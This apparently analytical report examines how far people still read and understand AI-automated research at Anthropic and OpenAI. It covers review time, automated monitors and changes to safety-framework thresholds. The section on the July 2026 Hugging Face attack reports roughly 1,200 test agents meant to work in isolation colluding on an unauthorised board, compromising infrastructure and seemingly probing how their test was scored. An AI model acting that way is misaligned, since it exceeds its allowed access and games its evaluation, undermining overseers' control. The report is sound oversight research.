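Readable reasoning, records and clear code are useful only if somebody reads them. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish a good deal about how much research their agents do, but very little about how much of it people read and no measure of how well people understand it. The evidence on both comes mostly from code statistics, counts of how often researchers step in, remarks by staff, and one serious incident.

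### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic could attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026. It considers this figure conservative, since some of the other lines came from automatic tools, and its leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure doesn't measure how much of the code engineers studied.

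In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. The quantity is still a problem for reviewers, because they have more code to check.

In September, Anthropic published a broader index of how much of its AI research is automated. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", doing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involved.

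By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so at least 64% was at level 3. As the levels are defined, moving from level 3 to level 4 means that people supervise Claude instead of directing it closely.

Anthropic had its own models make these ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. This is a practical way to classify a huge amount of work, but it can only account for supervision that left a written trace. An engineer who spent an hour reading an agent's code without commenting might look the same in the records as one who never opened it.

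OpenAI measures how long its agents run. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, including time used by agents that other agents started. Several agents often run at once, so this doesn't mean that one agent did three days of a researcher's work in a day.

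The work is also unevenly spread. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. The researchers who delegate most therefore probably have far more to check than the average researcher.

### The time left for review

Suppose an OpenAI researcher spends two hours of an eight-hour day checking agents' work. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less time in total than its people worked, so each researcher would have had, on average, less than eight hours of agent work to check and could have spent at least 15 minutes on each hour. By mid-August, the average had risen to 24.8 hours, which left just under five minutes for each hour. Spending 15 minutes on each would have taken 6.2 hours a day, leaving less than two hours for everything else.

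This is only a rough guide to the burden, because agents spend some of their running time waiting for programs to finish, people don't need to read everything, and another model can summarise the rest. But a researcher who reads only part of the work has to choose which part. If the researcher relies on the agents' own summaries to choose, they are most likely to miss whatever the agents left out.

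Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Its automated monitor analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A separate system checks for problems afterwards and sends about 50 transcripts a week to people, who review them for misbehaviour. Researchers also read some of their own agents' work as part of their jobs, but Anthropic doesn't publish how much.

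### Who reviews the code

Claude reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before it can merge, looking for bugs and security flaws. Engineers still review code, but Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, says AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. As with Anthropic's figures, approval could mean anything from reading the code carefully to glancing at the test results.

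Anthropic studied past bugs on the Claude website that people had missed, and found that Claude would have caught about a third of them. It would presumably have missed the other two-thirds. The training errors that exposed Claude's reasoning to graders also went unnoticed at first, and those errors are closer to AI research than website bugs are.

Anthropic also says Claude's code is getting easier for engineers to understand and build on. Many of its staff, though not all, think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. This suggests that people could understand much of the code if they read it.

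Some OpenAI researchers have said that they or their colleagues now read little code themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote one of them, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that people were losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research done by models, and that he barely looked at raw code himself. Another, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first had produced. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

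Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who created the company's coding agent, published a guide in July to the steps organisations go through as they adopt AI. He put Anthropic on step 3, where automatic reviews check the code and people intervene only for exceptions, and said it was working towards step 4, where agents start most other agents. Bodkin and colleagues note that nothing in the process he describes for step 3 requires documentation that people can understand.

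These remarks come from a few individuals, and the first two are from people who were expressing worry publicly or thinking aloud. They also concern code, which a researcher might reasonably leave unread while still examining the experiment's design and results. But they are the most direct public evidence of what researchers read, and they are consistent with one another.

Outsiders can't see the developers' own codebases, but the public projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, from 224 organisations, provide more data. Where the study found no sign of AI use, the share of changes that another person formally reviewed held steady at about 80%. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for who had written the changes. Reviewers were therefore still reviewing changes at nearly the old rate,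 but they were writing far fewer comments per line.

One explanation is that reviewers have a fixed amount of attention. Regular contributors who used AI were submitting about three times as much code in mid-2026 as in early 2024, while comments per line on AI-assisted changes had fallen to 36% of their earlier level. Multiplying 3 by 0.36 gives about 1.1, so each contributor's work received roughly as many comments as before, spread over three times as much code. This is only approximate because it combines a median with an average. If it is right, reviewers were working about as hard as before, but each line was getting about a third of the attention.

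### What an intervention shows

OpenAI examined six months of records and found that people had intervened in over half of its agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier estimated those times and judged whether each task had succeeded. The interventions show that someone was paying attention at some point in those tasks.

The number of interventions doesn't show why researchers stepped in. In the training recipe example, one researcher might notice the possible overlap and ask the agent to repeat its test with unseen questions. Another might see an error message and tell the agent to fix the error. OpenAI would count one intervention in each case, but only the first researcher would have learned anything about whether the 2% saving was real.

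OpenAI also counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. That makes sense for measuring success, but it favours tasks where the right answer is easy to recognise, such as repairing a broken program. The count is more likely to leave out research where it isn't clear what a good result would look like, which is the research people most need to understand.

A low rate of intervention is just as hard to interpret. In the remaining successful long tasks, fewer than half of the total, the researcher never intervened, so an agent did at least half a day's work without correction. The researcher may have read the finished work carefully and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it at all.

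Anthropic's measure of success has a similar weakness. A Claude model counts a session as successful if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. A user who stops checking also stops making corrections, so the success rate will go up unless the judging model detects the mistakes the user missed. Success on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Most of that rise probably comes from better models, since Anthropic's tests with fixed goals also show large gains.

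### What staff say about their own work

When Anthropic surveyed its researchers in March 2026, the median estimate among 130 staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

Others are more doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making researchers' work five times faster would double the overall pace of AI progress, so a real fourfold gain should already be having a dramatic effect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys.

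If researchers struggle to judge their own speed, their answers to a survey about how well they understand their agents' work would be even harder to trust, because people who have misunderstood a result often don't know it. One Anthropic employee described finding out only when something failed, writing that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore." Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the remark, which it took from an internal discussion, but it doesn't say how many of its staff would agree.

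Experiments can measure people's understanding directly instead of relying on what they report. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, who had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't make them significantly faster. Experienced researchers directing agents in their own field might do better, because they already know what to look for. The result is more worrying for new staff, who may never build that knowledge if agents do the work from the start.

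### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that a developer can learn a lot from its records, but may learn it late. The AI agents behind the attack were taking a test of their hacking skills, which isn't research in the strict sense. But they were working in large numbers inside OpenAI, which found that they had also compromised its own research infrastructure.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI shut down its training service on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It did so after discovering the breach of its own infrastructure, but it did not give the date of that discovery in its September post.

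METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The records were good enough for outsiders to work out who had taken part, how they had cooperated and, with less certainty, why. A group of 700 people would rarely leave such a full account. This supports the argument by Chan and colleagues that agents can be easier to audit than human researchers. But OpenAI didn't shut down its training service until the attack was over, and the public explanation of the agents' motives came more than six weeks after the attack.

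Ordinary research could go wrong in the same way, and the problem could take longer to discover. Hugging Face had strong reason to notice an intrusion, but nobody outside the developer would notice a misleading recipe change. The records would have to prompt someone inside to look, and Anthropic's "eyes on everything" project would have to do the same.

### How developers could measure understanding

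Chan and colleagues propose tracking the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Several of their 14 measures would help show how well people understand the research. For instance, companies could record how researchers divide their time and compare the hours spent checking with the amount agents produce. They could also list the actions AI may take without human approval, so outsiders would know which decisions no person sees.

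Bodkin and colleagues would add evidence from the logs of people's conversations with agents, such as how precisely researchers specify a task, how long they spend inspecting the output, and whether they question it. They would also check whether documentation matches the finished work. They would use these measures to decide where to look more closely. The measures don't prove that anyone understands the research, and the paper warns that understanding could be poor even if the numbers were stable.

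The table compares five of these proposals with the nearest thing that Anthropic or OpenAI has published.

| Proposed measure | Proposed by | What it would help show | Nearest published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time researchers spend on oversight | Chan and colleagues | Whether people have time to check agents' work | None |
| Defects in AI-produced work, sorted by how much review it received | Chan and colleagues | Whether review catches mistakes | Anthropic's study of past bugs on its website |
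| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Chan and colleagues | Whether people rely on their own judgement | OpenAI's general statement that people make these decisions |
| Signs of inspection and questioning in agent logs | Bodkin and colleagues | Whether people look closely | OpenAI's count of interventions |
| Interviews without AI help | Bodkin and colleagues | Whether the people responsible can explain the work | None |

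Only the interviews would test understanding itself. They build on a proposal by Lin and colleagues (2026) for a minimum level of human understanding, below which oversight would be meaningless. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors choose some of the work at random and give the team too little notice to study for the interview. If the team failed, any release that depends on the work would be paused until the team could explain it.

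A company wouldn't need many interviews to discover a widespread problem. If a quarter of its projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. For a first trial, Bodkin and colleagues suggest at least 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding a failure if one project in ten would fail. They estimate that the trial would take two auditors three months and use about 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting training the auditors and giving them access.

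No frontier developer appears to have used interviews to test what its staff understand. Auditors might disagree about what counts as an adequate explanation, and a trial that found no failures could mean either that the staff understand their work well or that the questions were too easy. But Anthropic and OpenAI already plan to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's evaluators will have access comparable to that of its employees. Outside evaluators would be well placed to run these interviews, though neither company has asked them to test what its staff understand.

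### In what sense people remain in charge

OpenAI says its staff still direct the research, assess its results and make the final decisions about its models. This claim is well supported if it means that people decide where the research goes and can stop it, whether or not they follow every step. High-level planning makes up very little of what OpenAI's agents write, its researchers still have to steer most long tasks, and the company paused training in July. Anthropic reports no area of research in which Claude works entirely alone.

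A METR study of Anthropic, conducted between August and October 2026 using internal data and staff interviews, offers some outside support too. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, mainly through the help it gave researchers. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

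People may even be wise to leave the details to agents. Anthropic finds that Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing goals, so an hour could be better spent deciding which experiment to run than reading code that has passed its tests.

But people also have to judge the results, which requires more understanding than setting priorities does. The published figures show that people still make these judgements. A trial of 22 interviews would begin to show whether they understand what they are judging.

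## How have the commitments changed as automation grew?

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research to its safety framework in October 2024 and has redefined it four times since. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned research models, and promised regular public risk assessments instead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their rules on automated research less often. None of these revisions added a requirement that staff understand the research AI systems do.

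### From replication to research

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, when language models were what it later called "essentially chat interfaces". The company promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its threshold for autonomous AI concerned replication, roughly a model's ability to earn money and use it to run copies of itself that people would struggle to shut down.

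In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that required more testing but not automatically stricter safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had decided that replication at the level it originally considered didn't need those safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, because they might bring advances too rapid and unpredictable for the company to evaluate. The worry was that people would fall behind, though more on the risks of new models than on the research that produced them.

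Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) split the research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights against theft by most criminals and other non-state attackers. It would also have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

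A model would reach the higher level, AI R&D-5, when it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic would then need security strong enough to stop governments from stealing the model's weights, and it expected to also need an affirmative case.

Anthropic's next revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), loosened the security standard for the lower level. The standard already did not require Anthropic to stop the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at AI R&D-4 came from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which protecting the weights would do little to prevent. It began applying the standard to its models the same month. The revision kept the requirement to write an affirmative case.

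### Two weeks in February 2026

Under these versions, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it admitted that ruling this threshold out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

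Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped AI R&D-4 and set a single threshold for automated research, which a model would reach if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". GovAI points out that Anthropic had previously defined the higher level this way. The new policy also dropped the affirmative case that AI R&D-4 had required. Anthropic instead recommended that all developers make a strong argument for safety once they reached the new threshold, and promised Risk Reports that might contain some of the same analysis as an affirmative case.

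### The threshold in numbers

Anthropic measures progress partly by effective compute, which combines the amount of computation used in training with how efficiently the developer uses it. In 2025 it estimated that, each year from 2018 to early 2024, computation grew 4.2 times, algorithms became 2.8 times more efficient, and improvements after the main training run contributed another factor of 3. Together, these increased effective compute about 35 times a year. Two years of progress in one year would therefore be an increase of 35 times 35, or about 1,200 times, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

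In April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this historical baseline with the rate of progress the company would expect without significant help from AI. In its example, computation and efficiency each triple every year, for a baseline of ninefold progress a year. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so the model would have to help achieve 81-fold progress (9 × 9) in a year. The lower numbers don't mean that Anthropic made the threshold easier to reach, because the example is only illustrative and leaves out improvements made after the main training run. Without those improvements, the 2025 estimates would also give a lower baseline, of about twelvefold progress a year.

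Anthropic also clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. This is harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because other things, such as computing power, can limit progress. The April version added that a model would also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost.

The July revision dealt with a case that the April wording had left open, in which AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if growth in computing power slowed, progress might fall from ninefold a year to threefold without AI's help but stay at ninefold with it. Under the April rule, Anthropic would compare the ninefold progress with the threefold progress it would have had otherwise. AI would have doubled the rate, because two years of threefold progress multiply to ninefold. Under the July rule, progress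 must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. If that rate was ninefold a year, doubling it would require 81-fold progress a year, so the model wouldn't have crossed the threshold.

The table applies both doubling tests to three cases, assuming that the fastest past rate was 9 times a year.

| Yearly progress without AI's help | Yearly progress with it | April test | July test |
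|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 81 times | Needs 81: met | Needs 81: met |
| 3 times | 9 times | Needs 9: met | Needs 81: not met |
| 3 times | 27 times | Needs 9: met | Needs 81: not met |

Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may well continue at the same pace. This reasoning makes sense if the danger is an explosion in AI capabilities. The July rule is also easier to apply, because Anthropic can look up its past rate of progress but has to guess what the rate would be without AI.

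Human understanding, though, depends on how much of the research AI does, even if the overall pace stays the same. In the table's second case, AI accounts for half of the year's progress, since each factor of 3 represents the same amount of progress. In the third, it accounts for two-thirds. Researchers could have lost track of most of that work without Anthropic crossing the threshold by this route. The other route would apply only when models could replace the whole research staff.

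In July, Anthropic also made a smaller change to the wording, from a trend that "could lead" to even greater acceleration, as the April version had it, to one that "seems likely to lead" to it. This gives the company more room to decide that it hasn't crossed the threshold.

These definitions matter because crossing the threshold activates Anthropic's main commitments that depend on competitors. They may matter soon, since METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Such tasks are only part of what the threshold measures, but small differences in its definition could determine whether Anthropic has crossed it.

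### Goals retired from the Roadmap

The February rewrite also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic retired one of the roadmap's original goals, "Upholding Claude's Constitution". Anthropic reports that it achieved much of this goal. It says it kept the public constitution up to date, measured how well its models followed it, and used evidence from interpretability in all its recent system cards. It says it also tested its arguments about alignment on models with deliberately created flaws, though less extensively than it had intended.

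The goal also included the check of training data against the constitution. Anthropic no longer runs this check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The company has promised to publish more of its thinking as it reconsiders its alignment goals.

It is reasonable to stop a check that duplicates other reviews, especially if it takes staff away from more useful work. But a clean result in 2026 is weak evidence about the training data that agents may assemble in 2027, when Anthropic thinks its systems might be able to automate its research. The retirement has also left Anthropic's documents slightly inconsistent, because the Roadmap still includes measures for upholding the constitution among the goals the company expects to have achieved by 2027.

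Anthropic made two smaller changes earlier in the year. In May, it decided not to set a further goal on data retention because it thought other internal processes would get the work done. In July, it changed the deadline for updating the public constitution. The 90-day limit used to start with a relevant internal update, but now starts when the company deploys a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it could mean the public waits longer.

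In October, Anthropic also added a goal that responds directly to automated research. By 15 January 2027, it will either publish a proposal for how governments could control the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. Its stated reason is that automated research could make progress too fast for governance or safety measures to keep up.

### The argument for not acting alone

Anthropic justified the February rewrite mainly by citing a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The pause could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

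Anthropic gave three more practical reasons when it announced the rewrite. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left Anthropic with a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some safeguards that the old policy implied might have been impossible for one company to achieve. For instance, RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as not currently possible. Anthropic considered defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

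The older versions also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in response to competitors. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The condition was looser from the second version onwards. Anthropic could lower its requirements if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk. To do so, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

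Before the rewrite, Anthropic started with strict requirements, which it could lower if it found that a rival was being careless. It now starts with weaker requirements, which become stricter only if it can tell that it is well ahead or that its rivals are being careful. It often won't be able to tell, so it may end up following the weaker requirements in practice.

One of Anthropic's commitments about competitors applies even if neither it nor its rivals have crossed the research threshold. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and could match it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay its models in the meantime. This might help spread a practice that improves human understanding, once one company has adopted it. For example, if OpenAI started interviewing its researchers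 about their agents' work, as Bodkin and colleagues propose, and this clearly reduced the risk of sabotage, Anthropic would have to try to match it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic. The framework tracked "model autonomy", a broad category that included both replication and AI research. In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI made self-improvement its own category and moved replication to a list of topics for further study. Anthropic had made a similar change six months earlier. Version 2 also added OpenAI's exception for careless rivals. OpenAI has not yet published the rewrite it promised in August 2026.

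Google DeepMind has had thresholds for machine-learning research since its first framework, in May 2024. In September 2025, it made its most important change for automated research by extending its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models past those thresholds. This strengthened its rules on research inside the company five months before Anthropic dropped the affirmative case. The current version, from April 2026, still requires a safety case for high-risk internal use.

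The table lists the revisions that affected automated research.

| Date | Developer | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | First policy, with a threshold for replication | Added |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | First framework, with a category for model autonomy | Added |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | First framework, with thresholds for machine-learning research | Added |
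| October 2024 | Anthropic | Threshold for AI research; replication becomes a checkpoint; wider exception for careless rivals | Added and loosened |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Two research thresholds, with an affirmative case at the lower one | Made more specific |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Separate category for self-improvement; exception for careless rivals | Added and loosened |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | Loosened |
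| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Safety case reviews extended to large-scale internal use | Added |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Lower threshold, affirmative case and pause commitment dropped; Risk Reports and Roadmap introduced | Removed and added |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Progress compared with the expected rate without AI; replacing the research staff also counts | Redefined |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Progress must also be double the fastest past rate | Loosened |
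| October 2026 | Anthropic | Constitution goal retired; goal on the pace of AI development introduced | Removed and added |

### The case against the rewrite, and the replies

GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to the February rewrite, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments and other companies to act. A Risk Report that admits an unacceptable risk but defends going ahead would not have the same effect.

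Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, gives the fullest reply in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written in a personal capacity. He expects a long period in which a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. If it paused during that period, others might think it was raising a false alarm. His example is Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons, which the company introduced in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

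This is a good argument against relying on a pause to alarm the world. But a pause could also give researchers time to work out what their agents had found, which would be useful even if no one outside the company was alarmed. Karnofsky doesn't discuss this benefit, perhaps because the old policy didn't make understanding the research a condition for resuming.

Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company had declared that a model had reached AI R&D-5, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone, which could have badly damaged its business. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. GovAI also sees a perverse incentive. One remedy is to make an honest answer less damaging to the company. Another would be to have outsiders, who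 would have less to lose, make the assessment.

Karnofsky and Anthropic's policy differ somewhat on competition. Karnofsky says he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a promise to pause if others do might achieve little, because those companies wouldn't want the deal. Regulation would then be the obvious solution. GovAI argues that Anthropic should push harder for regulation, while recognising that the political climate makes this difficult.

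GovAI also thinks Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying very capable models. Karnofsky warns that rigid commitments can turn out to be mistakes, and that staff may then follow the letter of a rule they no longer believe in. This objection applies more strongly to promising particular safeguards years in advance than to GovAI's less demanding suggestions.

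Competition gives a company a reason not to stop development when its competitors don't, but a much weaker reason not to check whether its staff can explain the work they approve. The small trial that Bodkin and colleagues propose would seriously hurt a company's ability to compete only if the company also delayed releases whenever its staff failed the test.

GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On automated research, this doesn't seem to have happened so far. Google DeepMind kept its safety case requirement less than two months later, and Meta added a section on loss of control. OpenAI's promised rewrite will be a better test, because OpenAI must decide whether to keep its duty to halt development at the Critical level.

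GovAI eventually took a more positive view of the rewrite. It had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and it preferred an openly weaker policy to a strict one that the company might abandon under pressure. Karnofsky also doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a voluntary policy. OpenAI did pause some training in 2026, but only for days or weeks.

### What explains the changes

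Anthropic says it revised its policy because it learned from experience, and the record gives considerable support for this. It usually gives a specific problem as the reason for a revision. For example, it couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the definition of the research threshold didn't cover a plausible case. Several revisions also made the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it required itself to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report.

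Anthropic has sometimes relaxed a rule after finding it hard to follow. In 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the testing interval to six months. Anthropic said this would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. That is plausible, but a company that changed its rules whenever they became difficult would give similar reasons.

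A less charitable explanation, which fits the timing, is that Anthropic loosened its commitments as its models came closer to the thresholds. Anthropic relaxed its security standard in the same month that it began applying the standard, and dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after admitting that it was hard to rule out. Between February and August 2026, as the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26%, the company removed one research threshold and made the other harder to reach in some circumstances.

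But dropping AI R&D-4 spared Anthropic very little work. The company already had the required security in place, and its sabotage reports covered much of what an affirmative case would have contained. AI R&D-5 was the difficult threshold because it required security against governments. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to achieve that security in time without slowing down drastically. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the admission of 10 February can't have started it.

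Anthropic loosened its commitment for the higher threshold because the threshold was getting closer, and it said so. It wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the later levels. This is compatible with learning from experience, since the company had learned that keeping its promise would require sacrifices it was unwilling to make. Anthropic might revise its current commitments for the same reason.

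The clearest pattern is a move from requiring safeguards to requiring disclosure. Before February 2026, Anthropic had to reduce the risk from misaligned research models to an acceptable level and explain how it had done so. Now it has to publish its assessment of the risk and explain why it is going ahead, so it can meet its commitment even if it finds that the risk is high. Karnofsky considers the change an improvement, because a report that describes the risk is easier to write honestly than one that has to reach a particular conclusion.

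Anthropic made exceptions to this pattern. It kept its existing safeguards against biological weapons, and it would still delay development in the situations that depend on competitors. The other companies don't follow the pattern. OpenAI still has its duty to halt, and Google DeepMind expanded the use of safety cases.

### What the revisions did for human understanding

The affirmative case was probably the closest any of these frameworks came to requiring humans to understand automated research. To write one, someone at Anthropic would have had to explain the company's reasoning about its research models, including the evidence on what they could do, how they behaved and how well the safeguards worked. The requirement would have taken effect fairly early, once models could do the work of a junior researcher.

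Even so, it covered only the risk from misaligned goals. In the training recipe example, an affirmative case would have explained why the agent was unlikely to plant something harmful in the recipe, but not why the recipe used 2% less computation. It also wouldn't have required anyone to know about the 39 discarded variants, and an agent could have drafted much of it.

The February rewrite introduced the "eyes on everything" goal, which could produce much better records of research than the affirmative case would have. But the goal relies on AI to read those records. Meta's April 2026 framework lists people losing the ability to understand AI decisions as a risk but includes no safeguard against it.

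One of Anthropic's July changes narrowed access to its full Risk Reports. Previously, all staff with regular security clearance received them. Now Anthropic must share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, and other cleared staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information relevant to its assessments is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. This is a reasonable security measure, but it leaves fewer people able to question the full evidence just as AI is starting to do more of the research that produces it.

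## Which commitments can an outsider check?

Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised more disclosure and fewer required safeguards. Disclosure only holds a company to account if somebody outside can tell when it is late, incomplete or wrong. An outsider can check a commitment fully if these five questions have answers:

1. What observable fact would show that the company had broken it?
2. By what date would the company have to act?
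3. Who outside the company can see the evidence?
4. Who judges whether the company succeeded?
5. What happens if it falls short?

A firm promise can be harder for outsiders to check than a stated goal. Suppose a company promised, "We will not use a recipe change that none of our staff can explain." That duty is unconditional, but no outsider would know which changes the company had used or whether anyone there could explain them. If the company instead said, "By next summer we aim to publish an account of every recipe change," that would be only a goal, but anyone could see next summer whether it had published something.

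Existing grading schemes mostly don't measure whether an outsider could tell if a company had broken a promise. The Future of Life Institute grades a company's safety practices as a whole. METR's reviews of Risk Reports are a good way to judge arguments about risk. METR rates whether the reasoning supports each main claim, whether the company has supplied enough information, and whether METR agrees. GovAI comes closer to assessing whether outsiders can check promises when it complains that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

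### The test applied

The table applies the five questions to the main commitments. The last column covers only what the companies themselves have said should happen.

| How to check it | Commitment | Sign of a breach | Date | Who outside can see it | Who judges | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | No new report | Mid-February 2027 for the next | Everyone | Anyone | Internal investigation, if staff report it |
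| Public documents | Anthropic: publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators | No proposal | 15 December 2026 | Everyone | Anyone | It must report the miss |
| Inside access | Anthropic: reach "eyes on everything" | Critical work missing from the records | 1 January 2027 | Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic | It must report the miss |
| Inside access | Anthropic: cover internal models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research | Such a model missing from the report | Each Risk Report | Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic | Internal investigation, if staff report it |
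| Inside access | OpenAI: halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards | Development continues without them | When a model reaches Critical | Assessors, if OpenAI admits them | OpenAI | Development stays halted |
| Inside access | Google DeepMind: approve a safety case before high-risk research use | Such use without approval | Before the use begins | Nobody by right | An internal body | The use must wait |
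| Inside access | Meta: validate safeguards before developing a critical-risk model further | Development continues first | When Meta rates the risk critical | Nobody by right | Meta | Development must wait |
| Inside access | Microsoft: pause if it can't reduce a risk enough | Work continues regardless | When the risk stays too high | Nobody by right | Microsoft | Work pauses |
| Not as worded | OpenAI: find ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop | Undefined | None | Nobody | OpenAI | Nothing specified |
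| Not as worded | OpenAI: accept no further loss of monitoring beyond a limit | Loss beyond an unstated limit | None | Readers of its published scores, in part | OpenAI | It needs new evidence of alignment |
| Not as worded | Anthropic: have Claude keep its work legible | No measure | None | Evaluators could sample the work | Anthropic | Nothing specified |
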